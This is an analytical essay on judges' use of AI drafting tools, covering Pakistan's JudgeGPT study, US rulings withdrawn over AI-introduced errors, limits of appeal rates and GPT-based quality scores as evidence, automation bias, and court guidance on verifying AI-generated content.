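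Targeted training increased the share of prompts for improving and summarising text and reduced the share of open legal questions, whose answers take more work to verify and are more likely to contain something the model invented. This shift is sensible because a judge can compare an edited paragraph with the original in a minute. But judges who took the targeted course submitted several times as many prompts as those who took the general course, so they may still have asked more open legal questions in total.

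The safer tasks have risks too. Lawyers in two Connecticut appeals said ChatGPT had changed their arguments while shortening their briefs. One of the American judges surveyed had heard from a colleague that an AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified.

### Whether appeal rates and quality scores reveal bad reasoning

Mehmood and colleagues argue that the extra output did not appear to reduce quality, because appeals did not increase and the written opinions did not get worse. Both measures could miss unsound reasoning.

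People decide whether to appeal based on the cost, the stakes and their chance of winning, as well as the quality of the ruling. A well-written but wrong opinion may persuade the loser to give up. Of the American examples, only the errors in *Shahid* came to light through an appeal, and the CorMedix and Wingate rulings were corrected without one. The defendants in CorMedix told Neals they were not asking him to reconsider, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, and a motion to correct the order exposed Wingate's errors.

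Even when bad reasoning leads to appeals, it may barely change the overall appeal rate. Suppose losing parties appeal 20 out of every 1,000 rulings, and AI adds unsound reasoning to ten of the 1,000. If the losers in those ten cases appeal twice as often as usual, the court will receive 0.2 more appeals per 1,000 rulings. In Pakistan, the estimated fall in appeals was about 0.15 per 1,000 for a typical difference in exposure between districts. A small change in how often other losers appeal could easily hide an increase of about that size.

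Reversals would be better evidence, because a reversal means a second court has examined the ruling and found a mistake. Mehmood and colleagues say it may take several years for appeal courts to decide enough cases. Counting reversals would still miss errors in cases nobody appealed.

To assess writing quality, the researchers collected about 4,000 opinions from before and after the training, submitted by participating judges. A GPT model compared an earlier and a later opinion by the same judge on clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall legal quality. It rated the later one higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training, and in 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers compared a sample without knowing which opinion was later. Their combined assessment matched the model's 70.6% of the time, almost as often as the lawyers agreed with each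 other (73.0%).

That makes the score a reasonable measure of what a lawyer thinks after reading an opinion, but much weaker evidence that the law in the opinion is right. The paper does not report that either the model or the lawyers checked the cited cases or the evidence. An opinion that relied on *Lowe* could therefore score well with both, as the Polish exam judgments at first impressed their examiners. GPT may also favour text that a GPT model helped to write, and the trained judges' later opinions contained more text that a detection program classified as AI-generated. Google's Gemini agreed with GPT on 70.0% of the pairs where both had a preference, which makes a bias specific to GPT less likely but doesn't rule out a bias towards machine-written prose that both models share.

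For a more direct test, lawyers could check a random sample of the collected opinions from each group without knowing which judges had used JudgeGPT. They would look up every cited case, search for contrary authority and compare the stated facts with the court file. A few hundred opinions would be enough to show whether serious errors had become much more common.

### Automation bias

A judge who reviews a machine-written draft may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. If the tool is nearly always right, however, her trust in it may be justified and a good use of her time.

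Most of the evidence on judges concerns risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this research and found no sign that judges rely too much on the scores. In the one randomised trial in a working court, with 1,891 cases, judges who received a score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Judges with and without the score did not differ significantly in how often they wrongly expected another crime or failed to expect one.

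Following a recommendation 70% of the time doesn't by itself show too much or too little trust, since the judges might have made many of the same decisions without it. Other studies in the review also found that judges frequently overrode the recommendations. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence fell over time, which suggests judges were not becoming dependent on it. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they made better use of details it did not have.

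This is reassuring about risk scores, but it is much weaker evidence about drafts. A judge can reject a score with one decision, but to reject a draft ruling she has to find the flaw and write something else. The draft also supplies the reasons, so she may never work out her own. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which judges showed anchoring, meaning that their later judgement moved towards a number or suggestion they had seen early. They also cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni, which found that judges setting bail claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A complete draft could influence a judge in a similar way, whether a clerk or a language model wrote it.

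The Neals and Wingate orders are poor evidence on whether judges show automation bias, since both judges say the orders were issued without the review in which such bias could have appeared. The intern and the clerk may have trusted the output too much, or may have expected someone else to check it. In the Minnesota trial, some strong students accepted AI revisions that weakened their memos. Their task was closer to a judge's review of a draft, but they were students and short of time.

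No published experiment appears to have given judges draft rulings with planted errors. Researchers could give every judge the same case file and randomly assign each one to read such a draft either before or after noting her own answer. If judges who answered first caught many more errors, chambers could adopt that order as an easy precaution.

### What judges are told to verify

The federal courts' interim guidance went out on 31 July 2025, eight days after the two judges took down their orders. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes it as suggestions to use until permanent policies are ready. It recommends that judges and staff independently verify all AI-generated content, use extreme caution with new legal questions, and consider whether to disclose their use of AI. It also advises against delegating decisions to AI and states that judges and staff are accountable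 for the work.

Pakistan's Supreme Court took a narrower approach in 2024. According to Mehmood and colleagues, the court cautioned that judges who use JudgeGPT must verify the references it generates and preserve human oversight. Read literally, the duty to verify references would cover *Brandt*, and probably *Lowe* if verifying a reference includes reading it. It would not clearly cover a false statement about the evidence or a conclusion that does not follow. The American guidance covers both because they are part of the content the AI generated.

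Neither approach deals well with omissions. A clerk can verify every sentence of a draft without coming across *Reyes* or the 60-day limit, and the published descriptions of the two sets of guidance do not mention a fresh search of the law.

Staff who must verify "AI-generated" content also need to know which content that is. Neals's policy separates drafting with generative AI from using ordinary research tools, which he says now unavoidably include AI features. The cite-checking tools in his chambers and Wingate's include AI, and their clerks have to verify the results. One judge in the American survey avoids the problem with an informal rule for staff and lawyers: "I really don't care about the source, I care about the result being correct." The Tenth Circuit's rule for filers likewise applies whether or not anyone used AI. Chambers could apply it to their own drafts and require a clerk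 to check every authority, quotation and statement of fact before the judge signs.

Disclosure is more useful in a court's draft than in a brief, because the parties have no other way to know they should look closely. If the CorMedix opinion had included a note that an intern used ChatGPT for the research, the defendants' lawyer would have known to check the quotations right away, and the shareholders' lawyers might have checked too. Litigants who object in principle to AI in rulings also can't raise that objection unless the court tells them AI was used.

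A judge can also issue the draft as a tentative ruling, so that the parties can respond before it takes effect. In the deposit case, the landlord's lawyer would then see the *Nairn* penalty in time to object. In an emergency, such as a request to block a law before the school year starts, there may be no time for a response, and the court then has to rely on a second clerk who reads the authorities before reading the draft.
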